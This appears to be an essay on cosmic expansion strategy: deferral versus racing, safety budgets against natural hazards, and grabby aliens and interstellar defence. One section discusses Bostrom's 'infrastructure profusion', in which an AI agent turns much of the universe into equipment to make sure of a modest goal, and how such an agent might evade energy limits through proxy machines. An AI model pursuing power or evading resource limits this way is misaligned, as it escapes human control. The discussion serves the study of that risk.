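In 2012, Shulman argued for deferral, or competing hard now in order to spend later, using the example of two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty region of space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could spread at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start producing welfare.

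The Eudaimonians would be at a disadvantage because they would have to carry instructions for creating happy lives later. But any probe able to build copies of itself in a distant galaxy must already carry an artificial mind, star charts and a vast technical library. The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this data, and the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested a slowdown of perhaps one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, which is much less than either group might lose to a collision or an awkward gap between stars.

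In an endless universe, even that delay would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything. After a trillion trillion light years of travel, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind. Shulman's case therefore depends on the reachable region being finite.

Present cosmology supports this assumption. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anything we send now to reach them. Astronomers express this boundary as a redshift, which measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, and *A Map of the Universe* at 1.69. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. The boundary exists only if the acceleration continues. Otherwise, there might always be another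 galaxy to reach, and deferral would have no natural end.

Because the region is finite, burning resources for speed, as colonists do in Hanson's race for the stars, is also worthwhile only up to a point. Shulman granted that the Eudaimonians would burn some systems early on, for instance to build huge rockets or to power research for the ships ahead, if this left them more to eventually turn into good lives. But each such sacrifice gains less as the accessible universe fills up, and burning the last star system would gain nothing, because ships launched from it would have nowhere left to go.

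In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith was less sure that the Eudaimonians could keep up. He imagined Locusts burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which nobody who wanted to use the first galaxy would do. Over 10 billion light years, a 1 per cent speed advantage becomes a lead of 100 million light years. Shulman's trillionth covers only the resources needed to carry the instructions, so it doesn't account for this problem. Carlsmith said the size of the problem depends on the physics of colonisation, in which he isn't an expert, and on whether wars in space favour the defender. Some of his acquaintances are confident about this, but he isn't.

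A singleton has less reason to hurry than Locusts do because it has no rivals to keep up with. It still has some reason, since galaxies that slip out of range before it arrives are lost for good. If it travels 1 per cent faster, it reaches about 3 per cent more volume, so it would burn at most about 3 per cent of its galaxies for that gain, while Locusts might burn all of them.

### Knowing when to stop

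Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work if patient colonists held a large part of the frontier at the start. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star system for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to have much effect on the competition there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

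This answer is persuasive for a machine that follows fixed instructions and makes accurate copies of itself. It is less persuasive for a republic, whose citizens would have to keep choosing to wait, or for a power that must spend a lot of its resources keeping its successors loyal. Distance makes the problem worse. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates how much of a spreading civilisation could never send a signal home, because the expansion of space would carry the sender out of range. The share is half of the civilisation's final volume if it spreads at about a quarter of the speed of light, and rises to seven eighths as its speed approaches that of light. The home world could never find out whether colonies there had stopped expanding on time, so the ships would need reliable instructions from the start, or orders sent soon enough to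 catch up with them.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson earlier examined what would happen to colonists who gave up the race. He imagined a colonisation wave a million years from now, with mature technology and no central control. As in his 1998 model, colonists at the edge invest nearly everything. Those who fall slightly behind take wild risks to catch up, and much further back one might expect only wreckage and abandoned colonies.

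But a lineage can stay competitive even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers behind. They need only a tiny fraction of the resources at a system that no longer matters to the race, so selection acts only weakly against leaving them behind. The settlers can then develop their own system and send ships to the empty ones nearby. Hanson concluded that even rare settlements like this would change the region behind the frontier from "dead and empty to lively and full". He also assumed that defenders would have the advantage in fights over developed systems, so the first to stay could keep what they had.

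How these settlers use their systems would depend on which lineages left them there. If two lineages were equally common at the frontier, but one left settlers in a tenth of its systems and the other in a hundredth, the first would leave ten times as many settlements. Hanson thought such habits could be fairly arbitrary, because the race would hardly affect them. So a region might end up full of art, or of people calculating pi, without anyone planning it before the race began. He was cautious about the whole picture, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

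A singleton could make the same choice deliberately. Hanson pointed out that if a strong, stable government made all colonists keep nearly the same personality for a million years, they would expand as slowly as that personality wished. The government would need to establish this control early, because once enough colonists with different aims had left at high speed, threats and rewards from the centre would no longer reach them in time to matter.

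If the power succeeded, it could start spending before it reached the last galaxy. With mature technology, a star system far behind the frontier can do little to help the ships at the edge. Its output could go to what the power values, such as happy lives or paperclips, while the newest colonies were still putting everything into probes. The switch from investing to spending would therefore move outwards behind the frontier.

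The owner of a system with no more ships to launch might still have a reason to wait before using its energy. Shulman mentioned that the energy could be drawn over trillions of years, since a colder universe would allow more computation for the same energy. He also noted that the need for defence could interfere with such a plan. Using the energy quickly would yield less computation but leave less to guard.

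## Protection against natural hazards

A power without rivals still has to protect what it owns from asteroids and exploding stars. If it could always make itself a little safer by using more resources, it might never spend them on anything else. Whether that happens depends on the hazard. Many hazards are local, so a power can survive them by living in several places. It can reduce others by building shields or moving out of the way. A few might destroy everything no matter what it did, so using resources on protection against them would be pointless.

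### Living in several places

Suppose each settlement has a 1 per cent chance of being wiped out in any century. A power with only one settlement can expect to last about 100 centuries. If it has ten, and disasters strike them independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

This safety depends on rebuilding lost settlements. Without rebuilding, the last of the ten would disappear after about 290 centuries on average, so the power would last only about three times as long as it would with one settlement. If the survivors replaced every loss within a century, the power would last about 10²⁰ centuries on average. They would need to found about one new settlement every thousand years.

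It also depends on the disasters being independent. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a disaster that destroyed every settlement at once, going from two settlements to ten would only halve the risk of losing everything.

Most known natural hazards affect only a small part of a galaxy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, affect one planet. In *Long-Term Prospects*, Ćirković and Vukotić (2016) discuss the danger from a supernova several parsecs away (a parsec is about 3.3 light years) and from a gamma-ray burst, a more powerful explosion, several thousand parsecs away. They conclude that no part of a spiral galaxy is safe from such explosions in the long run. But a power spread across the Milky Way could lose the systems near one explosion and resettle them later. These explosions have also become rarer as the universe has aged, which helps a long-lasting power.

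Estimates of natural extinction risk for humans on Earth are already low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred limits on the extinction rate from how long humans have survived, assuming the rate was constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, at which the chance would be one in ten. The two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived give a tighter limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

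One objection is that only survivors are around to estimate extinction rates, so their history will look safe even if they were just lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that humans had to take some step, such as developing language, before they could study the question. If extinction rates were high, the few species that took this step would mostly have taken it early, and so would have a short history. Our long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction can be much larger if the step always takes about the same very long time, but they found this implausible.

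These figures don't carry over to a power spread over many planets, because they measure the chance that humans die out on Earth, and a disaster there could leave other planets unharmed. Even on Earth, *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction. The figures are also based on ancestors who couldn't deflect an asteroid or build a nuclear weapon, so they leave out modern protection and modern dangers. They are more relevant to a natural hazard that would strike everywhere at once, because spreading out wouldn't have helped our ancestors survive it and wouldn't help a galactic power either.

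According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks that a singleton (a power without rivals) with no more than human intelligence could take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient and careful about risks to its existence.

### How much to spend on safety

Some protection does use a lot of resources. Ćirković and Vukotić suggest guarding a planet from a nearby explosion with a swarm of small objects or particles held in place by electromagnetic fields. A more advanced civilisation might enclose its star in a shell that also blocked radiation, or remove matter from a dangerous star to delay its explosion. A star's lifetime is roughly proportional to 1/*M*³, where *M* is its mass, so halving the mass would make it last about eight times as long. The work would have to start early, since the most massive stars live for only one to ten million years.

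Bostrom argues that even a power that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build stronger defences and to run computers that worked out better ways to use the planet. A single self-copying probe could start the expansion, so even tiny further improvements might be worth having.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Let *h* be the hazard rate with no protection, and let a power devote a share *s* of its output to its safety budget. Suppose this lowers the hazard rate to

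*h*·e^(−*as*),

where *a* measures how well protection works. The power spends the remaining 1 − *s* on its final goals for as long as it survives. Its expected lifetime is 1 divided by the hazard rate, so its expected total spending is

(1 − *s*)·e^(*as*)/*h*.

The power's total spending on what it values, over its whole lifetime, is greatest when the share of output it spends on safety is *s* = 1 − 1/*a*. If *a* is 20, the best safety budget is 95 per cent of output. Moving another 1 per cent of output into safety makes the power last roughly 20 per cent longer, which is worth doing until that 1 per cent is a fifth of the output left for what it values.

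The best safety budget doesn't depend on the annual hazard, *h*. A power should spend 95 per cent of its output on safety whether the hazard is 1 in 1,000 per year or 1 in 870,000. More effective protection leaves even less for everything else, because the best safety budget rises to 99 per cent if *a* is 100.

If there is also an unavoidable hazard *u*, the total hazard rate is *h*·e^(−*as*) + *u*. The table shows the best safety budgets when *h* is 1 in 1,000 per year and *a* is 20, with spending measured in years of total output. With no safety budget and no unavoidable hazard, the power would expect to last 1,000 years and spend 1,000 years of output.

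| Unavoidable hazard per year | Best safety budget | Expected lifetime in years | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 178 billion | 8.9 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 76% | 790 million | 190 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (1% of *h*) | 35% | 92,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10% of *h*) | 25% | 9,300 | 7,000 |

Once the power has brought the avoidable hazard well below the unavoidable one, further protection hardly extends its life. More effective protection then leaves more resources for other uses, because a smaller budget removes nearly all of the avoidable hazard. If the unavoidable hazard is 1 per cent of *h*, raising *a* from 20 to 100 lowers the best protection budget from 35 per cent of resources to 9 per cent.

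*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of curve, in which risk falls exponentially with spending towards a minimum that no amount of spending can remove, to the risk of artificial intelligence destroying humanity. Jones noted that the framework would also work for asteroids. In his main example, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and half of it is unavoidable. He found that people who cared nothing about future generations should still spend 15.8 per cent of their income on reducing it.

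The 95 per cent figure depends on protection continuing to work until, at that budget, it has cut the hazard rate by a factor of 178 million. No real shield is likely to do this, since a power that has dealt with asteroids still faces supernovae and perhaps hazards it doesn't know about. The model also sets the cost of safety as a share of output, while many physical defences have a fixed cost. A planet's asteroid shield needn't cost more just because the power has settled a thousand other planets.

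The model also leaves out growth, which can make a large safety budget less of a sacrifice. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies a society whose technology makes it both richer and more dangerous. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they devote a rising share of their output to safety. In the long run, the share left for consumption may shrink towards zero while consumption itself keeps growing. In the paper's main example, the share eventually falls by about 1.2 per cent a year and consumption grows by about 0.8 per cent. A singleton in this position would put nearly all its output into safety and still spend more each year on what it valued. The paper's hazards come from technology, however, so its results apply to natural hazards only by analogy.

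An end date also limits the safety budget, because the ability to survive for 178 billion years is of no use if everything will end in a million. With *h* at 1 in 1,000 and *a* at 20, an end date a million years away lowers the best budget from 95 per cent to about 43 per cent. With the same end date but *h* at only 1 in 870,000, the best budget is about 12 per cent. If the end is 10 billion years away and *h* is 1 in 1,000, the best budget is still about 83 per cent.

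### Hazards that nothing can prevent

An unavoidable hazard makes a power less secure, but it also gives the power a reason to stop spending resources on protection. The best-known candidate is vacuum decay. In physics, the vacuum is the state of the fields in empty space. Our vacuum may be only metastable, which means that a lower-energy state exists and space could in principle drop into it. If this happened anywhere, a bubble of the new vacuum would change the laws of physics inside it and spread at almost the speed of light, too fast for any warning to arrive much before it.

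*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 physicists, of whom 20 answered. On average they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, implies it. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, many because they doubted that the theory holds at the high energies involved. The other six chose 50 per cent, often to indicate that they had no idea.

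Even within the Standard Model, whether the vacuum is stable or metastable depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the boundary at about 171.5 GeV (a unit of mass used for particles), and some leading measurements are too close to this value to determine which it is.

If the vacuum is metastable, spontaneous decay may still be too rare to matter. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) calculates a rate of about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube more than three billion light years on each side. A power could only ever reach several hundred such volumes, so the total rate would still be negligible. In the safety model, this hazard would leave the best budget at 95 per cent. Vacuum decay would free resources for other uses only if it were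 far more likely than the Standard Model implies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that it happens less than once in a billion years, and a rate right at that limit would lower the budget to the table's 76 per cent.

Spreading out might eventually help even here. The bubble can't travel faster than light, so once the universe's expansion has carried groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, a bubble that starts in one group will never arrive at the others.

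The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 physicists gave a probability of zero, some because the hot early universe should already have triggered such a decay. Five gave 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows. If they are right, a singleton could also use its safety budget to reduce this danger by forbidding the experiments.

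Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, gives a more general account. It calls a threat inevitable for an agency if the threat will eliminate that agency whatever it does, and universal if this is true of every possible agency. An agency may be able to delay such a threat, but not for ever. Besides natural vacuum decay, its candidates include several ways in which the universe might end:

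- In a heat death, no usable energy differences remain, so nothing can process information.
- In a Big Rip, the expansion of space accelerates until it tears everything apart.
- In a Big Crunch, the universe collapses to a point of infinite density.

Running out of some other essential resource would have the same effect.

The post concludes that if any such threat exists, nothing can be a singleton in the sense of being able to prevent *all* threats to its existence. Bostrom's 2005 definition does have this problem if taken literally. Limiting the definition to threats from other agents easily fixes the problem, and the argument about competition requires only this narrower definition.

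The mathematics of survival supports the post's pessimism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rate, added up over all future time, is finite. A rate that falls like 1/*t*² meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/*t* doesn't, and neither does any constant rate, however small. A power that accepts this faces the same choice as one with a fixed end date, except that it might also invest in delaying the end.

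### Removing the last doubt

A power may also want to guard against the possibility that it has unknowingly failed to reach its goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that such precautions could lead to "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves an apparently modest goal.

John Danaher, in an essay for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, explains the argument using an artificial agent that has to make at least a million paperclips. If the agent has no other goal, it has no reason to stop at a million. Its sensors could be faulty or its memories false, so it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Making more clips slightly raises the probability that it has, and so might building an enormous computer to look for mistakes in its reasoning.

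Asking an agent for exactly a million paperclips would prevent it from making spares, but it could still count and inspect the clips again and again. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, has the same weakness because the agent can't be certain its total is within it.

The argument assumes that checking is free. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility (roughly, the average value of the results it expects). Bostrom notes, however, that information is worth nothing to an agent that knows it will never act on it, so another count is useful only if it might lead the agent to correct a mistake. In his version, an agent that has made 32 paperclips keeps testing them only if testing has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do.

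Even a small loss from each check can give an agent reason to stop checking. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has miscounted, and each check makes this chance ten times smaller. If each check uses up a millionth of the value of success, the first four are worthwhile and reduce the chance to one in a million, but a fifth would use up slightly more value than it added.

An ambitious goal can give a power a reason to limit its infrastructure. If a power wants as many happy lives as possible, every planet it turns into a computer for checking its work leaves room for fewer of them. A power that wants only 32 paperclips gives up nothing by converting planets, so it could fill the galaxy with infrastructure.

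Designers could instead have the agent accept any plan with, say, at least a 95 per cent chance of success, an approach known as satisficing. Bostrom objects that this rule does not favour small plans. Turning a galaxy into factories and inspection equipment also has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips, and it might be the first plan the agent considers. Designers could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but somebody would then have to define resource use correctly.

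*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, suggests that aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make long-term investment less attractive. None of them rules it out. A risk-averse agent may want more checks. Impatience has less effect than one might expect, because an agent that discounts the future cares less about what a later probe will bring back but also, as Bostrom points out, about the resources that probe will use. As with any other investment, only a discount rate above the return would stop the expansion.

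Readers of the notes proposed limiting the energy, space or computing time that an agent could use. One argued that it would be enough to ask for ten paperclips and no further action, without killing anyone or disturbing the world, since an agent that couldn't understand "disturbing" wouldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. But a disturbance is harder to define than a paperclip, which has a simple physical description. Almost any action disturbs the world a little, so somebody has to decide which disturbances count. A limit on energy is easier to measure, but an agent could get around it by setting up other machines whose energy use didn't count as its own.

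All these remedies are for an agent that treats any remaining doubt as a reason to act. Another reader, citing the economist Herbert Simon, replied that people settle for what is good enough and move on to the next problem, and that a sensibly designed mind would do the same. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that formal arguments for power-seeking may show that agents try to become better able to achieve their goals, but don't show what an agent would count as achieving them. Danaher wasn't sure what to make of such remote possibilities, or how seriously to take them when the agent might be so powerful.

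The danger is therefore greatest for a machine that has one small goal and maximises the probability of achieving it. A republic that wanted a million paperclips would probably count them only once or twice before its citizens wanted to spend the money on something else.

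## The chance of meeting aliens

A power that controls its whole planet and every colony nearby still isn't a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, if aliens are within reach. It can't rule them out by looking. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away takes a billion years to arrive, so if aliens there started to spread 900 million years ago, we couldn't see it yet. How much the power can safely spend on what it values depends on how likely it thinks aliens are and how many resources it would need to be ready for them.

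### The grabby aliens model

The best-known estimate comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The paper models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and give up territory only to one another. Nobody in our position could arise inside such a region.

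In the model, evolution has to pass several "hard steps" to produce advanced life, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. Hanson and colleagues used 6 as their middle estimate of *n* and considered 3 to 12 plausible.

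If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so we would expect nearly all civilisations to arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are here so early by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. After that, nobody else can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that finds itself in an empty region has to be early.

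Hanson and colleagues estimated how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as typical for a civilisation about to become grabby. They estimated the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no alien regions. If aliens spread slowly, we would probably see some of their regions already, and most would look much wider than the Moon. If aliens spread at close to the speed of light, they would reach a place soon after becoming visible from it, so few unoccupied places would be able to see them. Hanson and colleagues concluded that grabby aliens spread at more than half the speed of light.

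On these estimates, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the density of galaxies used in the estimates, each territory would be about the size of a sphere with a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. A power from Earth would therefore have rivals within reach, but it might see no sign of them for hundreds of millions of years.

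### Criticisms and new estimates

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, questioned whether there were any hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983 to explain why humans appeared about 5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is within a factor of two of the Sun's 10-billion-year lifespan. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligent life takes to evolve should be similar to the lifespan of a star. But if evolving intelligent life usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few planets where it does evolve will tend to produce it late in their star's life.

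Mills and colleagues proposed what they considered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, without claiming to have disproved that model. They suggested that the Earth's surface may have been unfit for complex cells, then for animals, and then for humans, until slow geological changes made each of them possible. If so, steps that seem to have happened only once needn't have been improbable.

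If they are right, civilisations like ours may be more common, which would mean more possible rivals. But it would also be less puzzling that humans are early, which would weaken the main argument for grabby aliens. In the grabby model, fewer hard steps mean that civilisations start at more widely scattered times, so each one gets more galaxies and waits longer before meeting a neighbour.

Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, accepted hard steps but doubted that grabby aliens explain our early arrival. If they fill the universe 20 billion years after the Big Bang, planets habitable since year 5 billion have 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, about three times as long as Earth took. With six hard steps, each of those planets has about 3⁶, or 729, times Earth's chance of producing one. So even if grabby aliens prevent later civilisations from arising,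 one would expect to find oneself on a longer-lived planet than ours.

Cook recalculated the odds under two rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence:

- *Self-indication* gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist. Under this rule, Cook found it almost certain that our descendants could meet many grabby civilisations.
- *Self-sampling* treats us as a random pick from the observers that actually exist. Under this rule, Cook was about 85 per cent confident that they could never meet any.

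The self-sampling result reverses if planets around stars that outlive the Sun can definitely support advanced life. The number of rivals also greatly affects how much of space a civilisation from Earth would get. In one of Cook's example worlds, about 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get about 0.1 per cent of the region it could affect without rivals. In another, only 150 arise in the same volume, and one from Earth would get 31 per cent.

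In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) dropped the hard steps. In this model every galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching something, such as self-copying probes, that spreads for ever and leaves no room for new observers. If launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion would have done so. Ten times as many launches would have filled 99.9 per cent.

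Kipping's figure for the density of galaxies puts about 4 billion galaxies in the region we can still reach, so one launch per billion galaxies means about four launches in that region. Hanson and colleagues expected far more rivals because hard steps make most civilisations start late. Those civilisations have had little time to spread, so it takes many of them to fill the same share of space.

Kipping pointed out that our existence alone doesn't show that launches are rarer than this, because even in a universe that is 99.9 per cent full, anyone in our position will be in one of the gaps. Under self-indication, Kipping's rough calculation favours a universe that is about 63 per cent full, where civilisations arise often but still have room to do so. Cook's and Kipping's conclusions both depend heavily on a dispute about probability that telescopes are unlikely to settle.

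### The case that nobody is within reach

Many people expect aliens to exist because there are so many stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argued that this expectation comes from treating guesses as known numbers. Scientists usually estimate how many civilisations exist by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. The paper gives a simplified example with nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If each factor is set to its middle value of 0.1, the chance of a civilisation per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is below 1 in 10⁴³.

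But if each factor is equally likely to have any value in its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations, but crowded galaxies account for most of it.

Sandberg and colleagues then randomly combined estimates that other scientists had published for each factor. This gave about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They thought these figures understated the uncertainty, because nobody knows how easily life begins. They estimated that this factor alone is uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude or more.

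The density of civilisations is so uncertain that aliens are unlikely to be at the right distance to be future rivals. Suppose the nearest expanding civilisation has to be between 100 million and 15 billion light years away, since we would probably have noticed a closer one and could never meet one much further off. These limits correspond to densities that differ by a factor of about 3 million, or between six and seven orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude in a range of 200 were equally likely, the chance of the density falling between the limits would be only about 3 per cent. The self-indication assumption raises this chance, because it gives more weight to universes with more civilisations.

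Carlsmith took a similar view when answering questions after his 2025 talk. He said people were too confident that we would run into aliens, and that the most natural explanation for the empty sky was that life is very rare and the universe very big. He called the reasoning behind grabby aliens "very fancy" and his own "very unfancy", and added that he could be wrong. The simpler explanation also has the advantage of not requiring aliens to behave in any particular way.

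Astronomers might find direct evidence of aliens. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, says that a civilisation that used energy as fast as it spread would form a roughly spherical region, which could look wider than the Moon from Earth. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without such obvious signs, and recommends searching for faint traces and for nearby artefacts, for example in photographs of the Moon's surface. Hanson and colleagues also considered that alien regions might look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, we can't use the apparently empty sky to infer how fast the regions grow, but astronomers might find their edges as long, faint arcs. Finding an arc would show that we have rivals, but a failed search would be little evidence against aliens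 whose light hasn't reached us.

### What an unseen rival would change

A power that might have rivals has a reason to claim territory before they do. Sandberg worked out how far it should aim in *Space races* (2018). Few galaxies are nearby, and probably nobody else will reach those soon. Aliens may have taken the many very distant ones by the time its ships arrive, so the power should concentrate on the distance at which it expects to meet others. If there is one expanding civilisation per cubic gigaparsec, the nearest neighbour will typically be about 1.8 billion light years away. If both start at the same time and spread equally fast, each will cover about 900 million light years before they meet.

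If the power doesn't know how common aliens are, it should divide its effort over a range of distances. Sandberg showed that if every order of magnitude is equally likely, each doubling of distance deserves the same effort. If aliens are rare enough, the power would never meet any and wouldn't need to hurry because of them.

This early race needn't use much of the power's resources. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system, converted to energy and probes, could send thousands of tonnes of equipment to every star in the reachable universe at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. But if two rivals can already travel at the highest possible speed, each may keep sending more probes in the hope that one arrives first, and this could use up any amount of resources.

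*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) describes a more dangerous situation, based on Cixin Liu's science fiction novel *The Dark Forest*. Civilisations in the story can't be sure of one another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly develop superior weapons. In Naudé's version of the game, a civilisation that discovers another gains by destroying it, because this removes a possible future threat. Since it loses nothing by striking, that is always its best move, and everyone else's best move is to hide. A power in such a world might be afraid to spend on anything visible from another galaxy.

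But this result depends on the assumptions that a strike always works and that nobody can strike back. Neither is likely to hold against a power that has settled many galaxies. Naudé noted that a strike might also reveal the attacker's position to others. Naudé's other argument is more persuasive for a large power. Even peaceful aliens have a reason to colonise their neighbourhood, because someone less peaceful might otherwise take it. Sandberg gave the same reason for expanding early, but it doesn't establish how much the power must spend on weapons afterwards.

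### Why the balance of attack and defence matters

Suppose a power has resources *W*, spends a share *s* on what it values, and puts the rest into defence. A rival attacks with forces worth *A*. If each unit of defence can stop *k* units of attack, the power is safe as long as *k*(1 − *s*)*W* ≥ *A*, so

*s* ≤ 1 − *A*/(*kW*).

If an equally rich rival puts everything it has into an attack and *k* is 1, the power has nothing left for what it values, just like a state with an equally productive neighbour that invests everything. The power can spend 90 per cent of its resources on what it values if *k* is 10, and 99 per cent if *k* is 100. Ten such rivals attacking together would leave it with nothing at a *k* of 10, but 90 per cent at a *k* of 100. In a strongly defence-dominant universe, a power can therefore spend almost as freely as if it had no rivals, even though it doesn't meet the definition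 of a singleton.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that war in space would favour defenders in most respects at about 80 per cent. An attacker has to send its forces a very long way, while whoever arrived first can build defences from a small part of the local resources. Sandberg gave another reason why claimed resources might be safe. A defender that can convert matter into energy could destroy its own stars rather than surrender them, so an invader would lose whatever it spent on the attack. This would deter only invaders who wanted the stars, not those who just wanted to eliminate the defender.

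The same commenter gave some reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge incoming weapons. An attacker might also be able to set off chain reactions, for example by making stars explode or triggering vacuum decay, which the commenter thought perhaps 40 per cent likely to be possible. Carlsmith's doubts about such confidence seem justified, since nobody has fought an interstellar war and the 80 per cent figure is one person's judgement.

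If attack has the advantage, the power's position depends on whom it meets. Two powers that both want to use their stars for things they value might agree to disarm, but one that seeks to maximise its power would refuse. Carlsmith told a questioner that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would either lose to such aliens or be drawn into a wasteful contest with them. But if no amount of preparation would help, the aliens are like an unavoidable natural hazard, and the power might as well spend its resources on what it values while it can.

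### Arming only the border

A large power might need to arm only its outer edge. Suppose it holds a sphere with a radius of a billion light years and has to devote everything within 10 million light years of the border to defence. The interior is 99 per cent as wide as the whole, so it contains 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of the volume, which leaves about 3 per cent for defence. At the galaxy density used by Hanson and colleagues, that is about 250,000 galaxies out of 8.5 million.

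The table shows how much of a sphere lies in the border region for three sizes, including the smallest and largest territories in their estimate.

| Radius of the territory | Border 1 million light years thick | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 million light years | 1.3% | 12.5% | 82% |
| 1 billion light years | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |
| 1.5 billion light years | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |

So how thick does the border have to be? One answer is that it should include everything that could send help in time. If aliens start from a distance *D* and travel at speed *v*, their light arrives after *D*/*c* years and their ships after *D*/*v*, where *c* is the speed of light. From a billion light years away, at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 10 million years after the first sight of them. Help travelling at the same speed could come from at most 10 million light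 years behind the border, and anything deeper would be too late. (This ignores the expansion of the universe and assumes that the aliens are visible from the start.)

At 75 per cent of the speed of light, the warning lasts about 330 million years, so help could come from much deeper in the interior. But with that much time, most of the interior wouldn't need to arm in advance. It would only have to avoid burning all its stars early, so that it had enough in reserve to switch from spending to defence when the warning came.

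The calculation can fail in several ways. For example, if total resources decide wars, a thin border is too weak, because an attacker can choose where to strike. If the border holds 3 per cent of the power's resources, one hundredth of the border holds only about 0.03 per cent. An equally rich rival could concentrate everything there, and the defenders could stop it only if each unit of defence were worth more than 3,000 units of attack. Without that advantage, the power would have to move resources outwards from the interior long before anyone attacked.

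It can also fail if defences take a very long time to build. Suppose a useful defence requires a billion years of stockpiling from the whole territory. The power would then have to start before it knew whether it had any rivals, and the interior would have to postpone its spending even if no rivals ever came. Research is less of a problem, because once somebody has designed a good weapon, the power can copy it in every border galaxy.

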